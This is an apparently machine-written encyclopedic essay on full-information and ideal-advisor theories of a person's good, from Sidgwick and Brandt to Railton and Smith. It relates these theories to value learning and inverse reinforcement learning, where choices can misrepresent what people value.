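# Full-information and ideal-advisor theories of a person's good, and their use in value learning

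## When choices fail to show what is good for a person

Full-information and ideal-advisor theories are accounts of well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. On a full-information theory, a person's good is whatever she would want if she had all the relevant information and reasoned well. On an ideal-advisor theory, it is whatever this idealized self would want for her actual self, with all her present limits. Henry Sidgwick described a view of this kind in the nineteenth century but did not ultimately accept it, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed versions in the twentieth. These theories matter to economists and designers of AI systems because both groups try to learn what people value from what they choose, and people often choose badly.

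Well-being is only one kind of value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, Roger Crisp uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds. The serenity of a Vermeer is good, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not giving it was good for the donor.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe a thirsty woman who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. They use the example against the simplest theory of a person's good, that what is good for someone is whatever she desires. The woman desires to drink what is in the glass, so on that theory drinking it is good for her, which is plainly wrong. The obvious amendment is to ask what she would desire if she knew what the glass held, since she would then not want to drink it.

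An older, similar case shows more exactly where the first theory goes wrong. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. Williams points out that we can describe the man's desire as a desire for gin or as a desire to drink what is in the bottle. The man has the second desire only because of his false belief. Likewise, the woman wants water, and she wants what is in the glass only because she believes it is water.

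A simpler repair is to count only intrinsic desires, those for things wanted for their own sake, as most desire theorists already do. This excludes the woman's desire for the contents of that particular glass, but it does not handle every case. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so the restriction does not exclude his desire. Knowing about the allergy would probably remove the desire, and Heathwood calls idealization, the appeal to what a person would want if she were better informed, the standard solution to such cases.

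Heathwood thinks desire theorists don't need this solution. *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005) compares two lives open to a thirsty man beside a polluted river. In one he goes thirsty for a while and stays well. In the other he drinks, enjoys it for some minutes and then falls ill, which frustrates many of his other desires. When all his actual desires are counted, satisfied and frustrated, the first life is better for him. A theory that counts only actual desires can therefore imply that quenching his thirst was good in itself but that drinking was bad for him all things considered. Heathwood notes that another advantage of this reply is that it doesn't depend on a guess about what a better-informed person would stop wanting. Someone could know all about his allergy to a pie and still crave it. Murphy (1999) also questioned the consensus among desire theorists that they must appeal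 to hypothetical, better-informed desires.

I would be a mistake, though, to conclude that choices are in order after all.

Heathwood's sum includes the days of illness, which nobody can infer from watching the man choose to drink. Both sides can agree that what the woman reaches for is poor evidence of what is good for her.

### Three ways to choose badly

The woman with the glass chooses badly because of a false belief, but missing beliefs can also lead to bad choices. In Crisp's example, a young man who has trained as a monk since early childhood can stay in the monastery or work outside it as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of what the other two lives are like. He might have been better off outside, even if he believes nothing false about cooking or gardening.

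Other people have the facts but reason badly from them. A traveller knows that his train leaves at nine, that the walk to the station takes forty minutes and that he must queue for a ticket, yet he sets out at twenty past eight. Repeating these facts would not help him, because he needed to reason better by adding up the times. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, trace forgetfulness and limited planning to the limits of human cognitive capacity.

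Systematic bias, an error that repeatedly pushes choices in the same direction, can also keep them from showing what is good for a person. Heathwood describes a man who knows that seeing the dentist is in his long-term interest and still doesn't want to go. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention the daily smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. They model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's appeal falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. The simplest version divides the reward by one plus the delay. With the delay in days, $100 now counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as only 55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are pushed back thirty days, the $100 counts as about 3.2 and the $110 as about 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the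 thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100, even though the amounts are the same and she has learned nothing new.

The three sources can occur together. Evans and his co-authors imagine Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She is open to temptation and failed to foresee it. Beth has similar tastes but predicts her own weakness and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. An accurate forecast of her own behaviour might lead Alice to take Beth's route, but it would not make the doughnuts less tempting.

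The source of the failure matters because a theory that improves only a person's information would not change the choice of the man who avoids the dentist. Idealizing theories therefore typically require freedom from errors of reasoning as well as knowledge. How much of each they require is covered in the next section.

People can also choose things that, in one sense, they don't want. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. When a smoker reaches for the packet, we can tell that he wants a cigarette in the behavioural sense, but not whether he is genuinely attracted to it.

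### Subjectivism and its rival

The argument so far has assumed that a person's desires have something to do with her good. Subjectivists about well-being hold that everything good for a person is good for her because of her own desires or similar attitudes. Objectivists hold that at least some things are good or bad for people regardless of their attitudes. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, suggests that an objectivist's list of goods might include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the list of bad things might include betrayal and deception.

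Subjectivists and objectivists can agree about which things are good or bad for a person and still disagree about why. Parfit gives the example of being deceived, which nearly everyone wants to avoid and thinks is bad for a person. Subjectivists hold that it is bad for her because she does not want it, while objectivists hold that she does not want it because it is bad for her. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* states the subjectivist claim carefully, saying that desire must ground a person's good, not merely track it. An objectivist could accept that informed desires reliably track a person's good, as a thermometer tracks the temperature of a room without making it warm.

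Objectivism handles the bleach case easily, because health is on the list of goods whatever the woman thinks of the liquid. It has more trouble when the list includes things a person doesn't care about. Railton thought that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Many people share this view. It is hard to believe that we benefit a man by giving him things that will never interest him at all, and critics call objective lists élitist for implying that we can. Some objectivists accept the charge and say that an élitist theory may be true. Others adopt a hybrid view, on which knowledge or friendship benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it.

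Railton's closing condition allows for idealization. A subjectivist who counts every present desire at face value ties a person's good closely to her, but leaves her little room to be mistaken about it. People plainly do make such mistakes, and they say so when they regret what they chose. If the standard is instead what she would want with better information and reasoning, she can be wrong today without an expert on the good life having to overrule her, because the standard still depends on her own responses to the facts.

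In a passage Parfit quotes, Sidgwick saw another attraction of such a theory, which is that its ideal element is a matter of fact, "actual or hypothetical", and brings in no judgement of value. Subjectivists most need to preserve this feature. The idealized self's desires can still be what makes things good for her if she gives up bad desires because she has learned ordinary facts. But if she gives them up because the theorist has specified that she wants only worthwhile things, the theorist has indirectly brought in an objective list.

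In Rawls's example, a gifted mathematician who is fully aware of what else she could do prefers to spend her life counting blades of grass. A subjectivist who requires only that desires be informed by the facts has to allow that this may be the best life for her. Some philosophers accept such implications. Sidgwick, on Parfit's reading, did not, and moved to the view that a person's good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. This view presupposes that some things are worth desiring and others are not.

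### Inferring values from behaviour

Economists reached the same question through the problem of measuring welfare. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of consciousness. Since nobody could measure these directly, he proposed to measure them indirectly, through money and the desires that people express by spending it. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and equated well-being with the satisfaction of preferences. They took choices to reveal preferences, so they could use choices as a measure of welfare.

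A value learner is a system that makes a similar inference, working out what a person values from her behaviour or feedback. For example, a social network may use someone's past clicks to decide which posts to show her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a machine should infer values instead of copying what people do, because copying fails when the machine has to do better than people or act in settings where it has never seen them act.

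In their paper's model, a person is in some state at each moment and takes some action. Her policy, π, is a full description of what she does in every state. Her reward function, R, assigns each state and action a number representing how much she values taking that action in that state. A planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the rationality, ignorance and bias involved. The equation p(R) = π means that what she values and how she decides together determine what she does. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are called a decomposition of it.

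In the bleach case, the policy includes drinking from the glass. One decomposition of that policy pairs a reward function that favours water and strongly disfavours poison with a planner that mistakes one clear liquid for another. Another pairs a reward function that favours drinking bleach with a flawless planner. Both produce the same action, so the action cannot show which decomposition is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general.

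Inverse reinforcement learning is the main technique for inferring a reward function from a policy. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.) To infer the reward function, the learner has to assume something about the planner. Evans et al. (2016) and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reported that researchers usually assumed optimal choice apart from random noise. Commonly, the probability of an action is taken to be proportional to e raised to the power α × EU, where EU is the action's expected utility, the value the person can expect from it on average. The number α sets the level of noise. When α is zero, the person chooses at random, and as α grows, she comes closer to always picking the best option.

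Suppose such a learner watches the smoker accept a cigarette on nine occasions out of ten. The odds are nine to one, so with α set to 1 the learner infers that the smoker values smoking over refusing by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units. It treats the one refusal as a mistake, though the smoker, who wants to quit, would say that refusing was his only right choice.

If a learner assumes that a person wants whatever she chooses, the reward function it infers will include her false beliefs and temptations as if they were values. More data will not remove them, because systematic errors recur in the same direction and so do not cancel out over many choices, as random errors tend to.

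Predicting a person's choices accurately does not solve the problem either. In a comment under the post by crazy88, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that a good model of the woman will correctly predict that she drinks the bleach, and that we would still want a machine to hand her water. He proposes separating what she ultimately values from what she believes, replacing her beliefs with the machine's more accurate ones, and running the decision again. Her values and beliefs are easy to separate because she wants water and has a false belief about what is in the glass. The smoker's case is harder because he has no false belief to replace, so someone has to decide whether his craving belongs with his values or with his errors.

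## What it means to be fully informed and to reason well

Learning the facts may leave the smoker's craving as strong as before. The craving may fade if he also becomes calm, or if he dwells on the facts until they affect him. Philosophers who tie a person's good to informed desire differ on which of these changes idealization includes, so their definitions can imply different conclusions about what is good for the same person.

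### Five definitions

The oldest definition began as a test for ranking pleasures in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if "all or almost all who have experience of both" clearly prefer it, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, notes that Mill trusted only such experienced judges to measure the quality or quantity of a pleasure. Mill allowed that these judges sometimes give in to temptation and choose the pleasure they rank lower, so he relied more on their preferences than on their choices. His test requires experience and excludes moral pressure, but it doesn't change the judges' tastes. Because the ranking depends on other people's tastes, someone who has tried both poetry and skittles and prefers skittles can be outvoted.

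This makes Mill more a precursor of full-information theories than a proponent of one. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, counts him as a hedonist, who holds that a life goes well when the person living it finds it agreeable. Sobel finds in Mill's test the idea that, for each individual, if she is fully acquainted with both x and y and prefers x for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then x does more for her well-being.

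In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick starts from Hobbes's claim that a man calls good whatever he desires, and narrows it to what the man desires for itself and for himself. But people want things they know are bad for them on the whole, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them, or revenge when their true interest lies in reconciliation. Sidgwick replies that the drinker foresees the ill effects without feeling them in advance, so he imagines the drinker with a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting the champagne would be like. To define a man's good on the whole, he extends the forecast to all the consequences of every course of action open to the man, and asks what the man would desire now. The forecast adds foresight and imagination, and the man loses a desire only if the forecast weakens it. Sidgwick holds fixed the man's present dispositions to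 want one thing more than another.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the idea to whole lives. On his account, a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose with "deliberative rationality", which means careful reflection on all the relevant facts and on what carrying out each plan would be like. Principles of rational choice first rule out some plans. For example, they rule out a plan if another would achieve all the same aims and at least one more. From the remaining plans, the person picks the one that would best realize what Rawls, in a passage Heathwood quotes, calls "his more fundamental desires". These desires stay fixed, but he can postpone or sacrifice lesser ones to make the plan work.

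The economist John Harsanyi held that only a person's own wants can be the ultimate criterion of what is good for him, a principle he called preference autonomy, but he excluded mistaken preferences. In the definition that crazy88 and a co-author quote, a person's rational wants are what he would prefer if he knew every relevant fact, reasoned with the utmost care, and were in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". The last condition rules out disturbing moods, and Harsanyi keeps whatever preferences remain once all three conditions are met. The condition on the state of mind is the hardest to apply, because we must already know what rational choice is to tell which state of mind favours it.

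Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which he summarized as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). In it, a person repeatedly and vividly attends to the available facts. The procedure removes desires that fade under this attention and keeps the rest, however strange they are. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure or arise from it, and he proposed that we use "good" to mean what a person would rationally desire.

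Heathwood restricts the facts to non-evaluative ones in his statement of the general theory, so the idealized self cannot simply learn that poetry is better than skittles and adjust her desires to fit. The definitions all look to what someone would want or prefer under better conditions. Murphy compares several such theories and observes that only Railton appealed to second-order desires, by asking what a person would want himself to want.

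### What each part of the idealization changes

Sobel's example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart shows why it matters which facts a theory requires a person to know. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Suppose that nobody else could know it yet either. Murphy points out that Brandt requires only knowledge of "established facts", while Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information. Her desire may well survive on Brandt's definition, but on Sidgwick's she would foresee the marriage in detail and probably stop wanting it.

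Brandt's limit keeps a person's good closer to what somebody could find out. But Loeb objects, in a passage gwern quotes in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, that if only the science of a person's own day counts, her good becomes implausibly relative to that science. For example, a man might have enjoyed working with asbestos before anyone discovered the danger. On Brandt's definition, the job could be good for him until the discovery and bad for him afterwards, though the dust harmed his lungs in the same way throughout.

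Vividness matters when a person knows the facts but is not moved by them. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, in a chapter on Brandt, describes a twenty-year-old who knows that at sixty he will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but who does not worry much because sixty is so far away. More ordinary information would not help him. If he could imagine the fear as sharply as he will one day feel it, he might lose his desire to start smoking.

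Vivid acquaintance can also create desires. Sobel imagines someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but who would love it if he tried. He could read everything written about pineapple and remain indifferent. Full-information theorists usually want to count the pineapple as good for him, so they require more than book knowledge. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, describes the requirement as comprehending one's situation and possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively".

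Better logical reasoning can change what a person would want even if she already knows every ordinary fact. In *Irrational Desires*, Hubin mentions a mathematical theorem that is unprovable, though nobody knows this. Suppose a mathematician wants to spend ten years trying to prove it. Harsanyi's careful reasoner might still want this, because great care doesn't guarantee that she will discover the theorem is unprovable. A logically omniscient self, who sees everything that follows from what she knows, would give up the project. Hubin thinks we are justified in ignoring such cases. That seems reasonable for judging whether the mathematician is irrational, but less so for judging whether the ten years would be good for her.

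Better reasoning about probabilities can change what a person wants even if she learns no new facts. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. A woman who knows these figures tests positive, concludes that she is 95 per cent likely to be ill, and wants a dangerous operation. Among 100,000 people, the test would correctly identify 100 patients and wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people. Her chance of being ill is therefore 100 out of 5,095, or about 2 per cent. If she worked this out, she might no longer want the operation.

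This correction matters much less on a theory that gives her every fact, because her idealized self already knows whether she is ill and can ignore the test. Skill in reasoning about probabilities matters mainly on a theory like Brandt's, which leaves her uncertain about many things, and for events that really are matters of chance.

Calm matters for desires that flare up and pass. *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (Raibley 2010) discusses road rage, in which a driver wants to take revenge on other drivers by steering recklessly. He may know the risks perfectly well at the time, but in the state of mind Harsanyi describes, he would presumably not want revenge at all. Raibley also describes a diner whose annoyance makes him want ketchup unusually intensely. Once calm, he would still want it, but much less. Raibley cites James Griffin's proposal to measure the strength of a desire by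 its rank in a "cool preference ordering" rather than by how strongly the person feels it.

Requiring calm also has risks. A widower in grief may want to keep every letter his wife wrote. If he were calm, he might be willing to throw them out, and it isn't obvious that the calm preference is the better guide to his good. His grief may be part of how he sees what matters, unlike a driver's anger, which distorts the driver's view of it.

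Coherence among desires matters when a person is informed, logical and calm but still wants things that conflict. Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives someone a very strong desire for an injection every morning. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, supplies are plentiful, and she suffers only if she goes without. If we add up her satisfied desires, weighted by strength, the addiction makes her life much better. Yet when she considers her life as a whole, she may prefer never to have become addicted. Rawls's theory can support this preference because it compares whole plans of life.

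Coherence alone does not determine which desire she should give up, however, since she could also make her desires coherent by dropping her objection to the addiction. Rawls avoids this result only by giving priority to her more fundamental desires, so he needs a way to tell which those are.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt's account is the most detailed of the five and is based on the psychology of learning. He described cognitive psychotherapy as confronting desires with relevant information "by repeatedly representing it, in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Suppose a man was bitten by a neighbour's dog when he was four and has wanted no dog near him since. He is now about to turn down a house he likes because the people next door keep a spaniel.

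The man begins by collecting the available, relevant information. For Brandt, the available information consists of what the science of the day accepts, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. The man might learn that the dog that bit him was starving and chained up, that few dogs bite anyone, and that the spaniel is old and placid.

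He then focuses on these facts, clearly and without doubting them. He does this many times, including when the aversion is active, such as when he is deciding about the house. Any change in the aversion must come from the information alone, so Brandt excludes the influence of a therapist's prestige, rewards and punishments, evaluative language, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. He calls this process "value-free reflection".

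The last step is to see whether the aversion weakens, and Piper explains why it might. The man acquired it through contiguity conditioning, in which two things that occur together become linked in the mind, and stimulus generalization, in which a response to one thing spreads to similar things. The procedure trains him to notice the differences between the dog of his childhood and the dogs he meets now. If the aversion would fade under this procedure, Brandt classes it as irrational.

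Brandt listed sources of mistaken desire besides unrepresentative experience. Some desires depend on false beliefs, and these may vanish as soon as the person learns the truth, without repetition. Others come from a culture that arouses them artificially, or from early deprivation, as when someone who grew up poor hoards money she will never need.

Brandt's definition has the awkward consequence that if the man's fear of dogs survives months of vivid reflection, his aversion is rational. Piper objects that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. This objection has some force against Brandt's use of the word "rational", but less against what the test implies about the man's well-being, because if the man really will be frightened every day, a house with no dog next door probably is better for him. Parfit's drug is a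 harder case for Brandt. It produces the desire for the injection chemically, without any false belief or misleading childhood experience, so reflection might never weaken the desire.

Piper also raises the opposite worry, that desires we would want to keep are vulnerable to deconditioning too. She quotes Brandt's reply that a desire is irrational only so far as repeated self-stimulation "would actually diminish it". Piper thinks this draws no real distinction, since "would" already takes us away from what actually happens. Her objection seems too quick, because what would happen still differs from what could conceivably happen. A wine glass would break if I dropped it on a stone floor, though we can conceive of it bouncing. Brandt can draw the same distinction for a particular person's desire. But he then has to accept whatever the psychological facts turn out to be, even if they include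 the loss of desires that seem perfectly healthy.

### Velleman's objection

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, argued that Brandt's instructions don't determine which desires survive when a person represents the facts. Facts affect our desires only when we represent them in some way, and different representations of the same fact can have different effects.

An example of Brandt's that Velleman discusses can illustrate the objection. A Harvard professor has a job offer in Los Angeles, and Brandt recommends that he ask whether he would prefer it after cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose the new job means ten hours of driving a week for forty-eight weeks a year. The professor can think of this as two hours each working day, which sounds bearable, or as 480 hours a year, which is twenty whole days and nights in a car. He can imagine the driving vividly under either description,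 but he might accept the job after dwelling on the daily figure and refuse it after dwelling on the yearly one.

Brandt's ban on evaluative language doesn't help, because neither description contains any. His requirement that the representation be "ideally vivid" doesn't help either. *Beyond the Obvious*, an article on imagery and decision making, recounts that people differ systematically in how vividly they imagine things, so Brandt cannot simply mean as vividly as the professor can manage. Even with a common standard, two representations could both meet it and still change the professor's desires in different ways.

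A better reply is that the professor should use both descriptions, since a competent reasoner can derive either one from the other by arithmetic. This would remove the effect of many careless framings, but it leaves open how much attention each description should receive. Brandt says that relevant items should share attention equally, and we don't know whether the drive, described twice, counts as one item or two. If it counts as two, the professor has doubled the attention he gives to driving merely by describing it twice. The order in which he considers the descriptions may also matter.

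Brandt could also favour the representation that comes closest to what the experience would be like. This fits Sidgwick's emotional forecast and is persuasive in the professor's case, since he will live through the drive one day at a time. If he accurately imagines an ordinary Tuesday on the freeway, he has some reason to trust his reaction to it more than his reaction to a yearly total. However, many things people want are not experiences of their own. A father may want his children to flourish after his death, but he will have no experience of their lives then for a representation to match.

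Brandt's best option is probably to accept a more limited result. A desire is rational if it would survive every accurate and vivid representation of the facts, and irrational if it would survive none. The procedure doesn't determine whether other desires are rational. Most ordinary cases remain easy, because no accurate description of bleach will make the thirsty woman want to drink it. But Velleman notes that Brandt expected his definition of "good" to settle practical questions about what to desire, choose and pursue. If the professor's preference changes with how the facts are described, facts and logic have not settled whether he should move.

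### Features, processes and impartial observers

A theorist can specify an idealized self in two ways. One is to list the features it must have, such as knowing all the relevant facts and making no mistakes in logic. The other is to describe a process of change that starts from the actual person, and to accept whoever results. In their post, crazy88 and a co-author reserve "idealization" for the first approach and call the second "extrapolation". They point out that an extrapolated self need not be ideal in any sense, because it is the right self only in virtue of the process that produced it.

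Harsanyi's definition lists features, while Brandt's describes a process. Rawls combines the two by describing an episode of reflection and setting the standard of information it must meet. Mill's judges are real people who have had both of the experiences they compare, so he needs no hypothetical self.

Whether we define the idealized self by a list of traits or by a procedure matters for the man who fears dogs. If the list rules out fears that come from unrepresentative experience, his idealized self won't be afraid of a spaniel. If we instead put him through Brandt's procedure, he may still have his fear afterward. The list guarantees a better result, but only because somebody has already decided that this fear is a defect. The list also leaves a lot unspecified, since people with very different characters could all know every fact and reason perfectly. We have to add that the idealized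 self otherwise resembles the man, and then decide which resemblances matter.

Describing idealization as a process makes the idealized person's connection to the actual person easier to see, because each stage grows out of the one before. But the process can also damage her. Someone who spends months vividly imagining every illness she might suffer could end up numb, and if only the outcome matters, her numbness would have to count as a guide to her good. The theorist can prevent this by requiring that she remain sane or responsive, but this adds a list of required features to the process.

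Both kinds of idealized self differ from the ideal observer in Roderick Firth's 1952 account of moral judgements. On this account, what is right depends on how any ideal observer would react. Much like a fully informed person, the observer knows all the non-ethical facts and can imagine them all vividly at once. But the observer is also disinterested and dispassionate, with no special attachment to any particular person or thing. An idealized self keeps one person's loves and ambitions, because a full-information theory is about that person's good.

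Suppose two sisters both want the piano their mother left. Even when fully informed and calm, the elder may want it for herself, because she loves playing it and would play it every day. An ideal observer might favour giving it to the younger, who nursed their mother for years and received nothing else. These answers don't conflict, because having the piano could be good for the elder sister even if it is right to give it to the younger.

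## Choosing for oneself and advising one's actual self

An idealized self can keep a person's loves and ambitions, but it loses the needs that come from her ignorance. crazy88 and a co-author imagine someone who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the times would be good for her. If fully informed, she would already know them and wouldn't want to look them up. The simplest full-information theory therefore implies that looking them up isn't good for her.

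Many other things, such as asking for directions or getting a second medical opinion, are good for people only because they lack information. The theory can also imply that something is good for a person when it would harm her. If a woman knew everything about wild mushrooms, she might want to gather some for supper, and she could do so safely. But in fact she can't tell a chanterelle from a poisonous lookalike, so the same plan could kill her.

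### The conditional fallacy

Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, named this kind of mistake and found it in the work of several philosophers of knowledge and in Rawls's definition of "good". Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, gives its general form. Philosophers often explain a property that something actually has by what would happen in hypothetical circumstances. On such an account, X is F if and only if, and just because, X would be G in circumstances C. The account goes wrong when putting X in C would change X in a way that bears on whether X is F.

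Suikkanen illustrates this with a shy chameleon. Suppose we define a red thing as one that would look red to normal observers in good light. The chameleon is green while it sits unobserved on a leaf, but it blushes whenever anyone looks at it, so it would look red to observers. By this definition, it is already red, even though it is green. The film case has the same structure. To find out whether looking up the times is good for the actual woman, we imagine her fully informed, which removes the ignorance that made it good for her.

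The fallacy doesn't affect every case. Telling the thirsty woman that her glass contains bleach would change what she wants but not what the bleach would do to her, so her informed desire is still a good guide.

A defender of the simple theory might reply that nobody wants to look up film times for its own sake. Looking them up is good for the actual woman as a means to seeing the film, which the informed woman would still want to do. This reply works for the film, but not for someone who loves finding things out. An astronomer may want to solve a hard problem for its own sake, and solving it may be one of the best things in her life, but if she already knew everything, she would have nothing left to discover.

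### Railton's repair

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) avoids the problem by separating the person who judges from the person whose good is in question. He starts with an actual individual, A, and gives A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about A's own body, mind, history and circumstances, and the laws that govern them. The result is A+, who knows all this vividly and never errs in choosing means to his ends. A+ then tells us what he would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if he found himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

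The words about finding himself in A's condition have to mean that A+ uses all his knowledge to judge what to want for someone who lacks it. If A+ really were in A's condition, he would share A's ignorance and want whatever A wants.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. His idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated as well as homesick, though Lonnie can't tell this from how he feels. Lonnie-Plus also knows that milk is hard to digest, so it would upset Lonnie's stomach further and worsen the dehydration. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness, though Lonnie-Plus knows how distasteful he would find them. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want himself, if he were in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids instead of milk, or at least to drink them.

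Railton says that Lonnie has an "objective interest" in clear fluids, and that something is non-morally good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests. Lonnie has this interest because of facts about his actual body, tastes and surroundings, and Lonnie-Plus forms his wish in response to those facts. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed observer who judges that a uranium sample has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The physics of the sample explains the judgement, not the other way round. Becoming fully informed may therefore change Lonnie-Plus without changing what is good for Lonnie.

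Lonnie's case illustrates the formula, but it doesn't show why we need two selves. He would presumably want clear fluids for himself if he knew he was dehydrated, so the simple theory gives the same answer. The two theories differ over whether to seek more information. Railton points out that A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it, but might still want A to seek more. This gives the right answer about the film times and the astronomer. Rosati (1995) applies the label "Ideal Advisor" to the views of Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton, but it fits Railton's best, because his definition distinguishes the two selves.

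Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, observes that Lonnie's case is also easy because drinking is only a means to his health. Zhuang then considers something a person might value for its own sake. David, another miserable traveller, feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. His idealized self might become a fan of music, but Zhuang objects that this would do nothing for the actual David, who may have no feeling for music. But Railton's advisor has to consider how the actual David would respond. If David would be bored at the festival all evening, his idealized self has good reason to want him to stay in, even if that idealized self loves music. If David would start to enjoy the festival after half an hour, his present indifference is no objection to his going.

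### An example to copy or an advisor to consult

The philosopher Michael Smith contrasted two ways of using an idealized self. On the example model, a person has reason to do what her idealized self would want to do herself. On the advice model, she has reason to do what her idealized self would want her to do. Smith was writing about reasons for action, but the same choice arises for theories of a person's good.

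Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, recounts a case that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. After a humiliating defeat, a squash player is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would want to walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player walked over, she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent. Her rational self knows this and would want her to leave the court and calm down.

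To write the difference in notation, let A be the actual player and A+ her idealized self. Let r(x, A) be what would happen if A did x, and r(x, A+) what would happen if A+ did x.

- Example model: among the options open to A+, pick the x for which A+ ranks r(x, A+) highest.
- Advice model: among the options open to A, pick the x for which A+ ranks r(x, A) highest.

| Action, x | r(x, A+): the idealized self does it | r(x, A): the actual player does it |
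|---|---|---|
| Walk over to the opponent | She shakes hands | She hits her opponent |
| Leave the court | She misses the handshake | She calms down |

A+ prefers a handshake to leaving and leaving to an assault. Her ranking is the same in both models, but the models give different answers because walking over would end in a handshake if A+ did it and in an assault if A did.

Suikkanen describes Smith's move as separating the evaluating circumstances from the evaluated ones, and notes that it helps only with some properties. It fails for a chameleon, which has no rational version that could give it advice. It also fails for moral theories that define right and wrong by the rules that perfectly rational people would agree to live by. Such people could want us to follow certain rules, but they could agree only on rules for themselves.

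Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the example model and argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One way is to describe the actions more generally. The idealized player wants to end the match without hurting anyone, which means shaking hands for her and leaving for the actual player. This gives the right answer, but only because we chose a description that covers both actions. To know that leaving is how the actual player avoids hurting anyone, we have to ask what she would do if she stayed, which is what an advisor would ask.

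### Which limits the advisor has to accept

The advisor can't treat everything about the actual self as fixed. If she accepted the man's belief that his glass holds gin, for example, she would have no reason to want him to put it down. But if she treated too little as fixed, she would recommend the handshake again.

Tubert uses a distinction between motivated and unmotivated desires to decide which desires the advisor should hold constant. A motivated desire is one that a person reaches by reasoning from another desire. For example, someone may want to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach and believes the bus goes there. If it doesn't, her desire to take the bus has no basis, and the advisor can ignore it. Her desire to be at the beach may not depend on any other desire. If so, it is unmotivated, and Tubert would have the advisor hold it constant, along with what she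 is able to do.

Applying the rule to well-being takes some care with cravings. The smoker's craving is usually unmotivated, so his advisor has to take it into account. But she can treat it as a fact to plan around without making its satisfaction one of her aims. She may want him to keep cigarettes out of the house, much as Beth takes the longer route to avoid the doughnut shop.

What a person can do also depends on how far ahead her advisor looks. The squash player can't control her temper tonight, but she might learn to over a year, so her advisor could want her to leave the court now and work on her temper later. Tubert warns against saying that a person can do only what she actually does, which would make advice useless, and against saying that she can do anything that happens in some possible world, which would ignore her limits.

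### How the fallacy can return

Railton's formula covers what A+ would want A to want and, more generally, what A+ would want A to seek. These can differ. Suppose a man is lying awake, and the more he wants to fall asleep, the more awake he becomes. His advisor would want him to want something else, such as to finish a dull chapter. If his good is whatever his advisor would want him to want, then finishing the chapter is good for him and sleeping isn't. This is much like the original mistake, because wanting to sleep affects whether he sleeps. The theorist can avoid it by asking what the advisor wants to happen in the man's life, instead of what she wants him to want.

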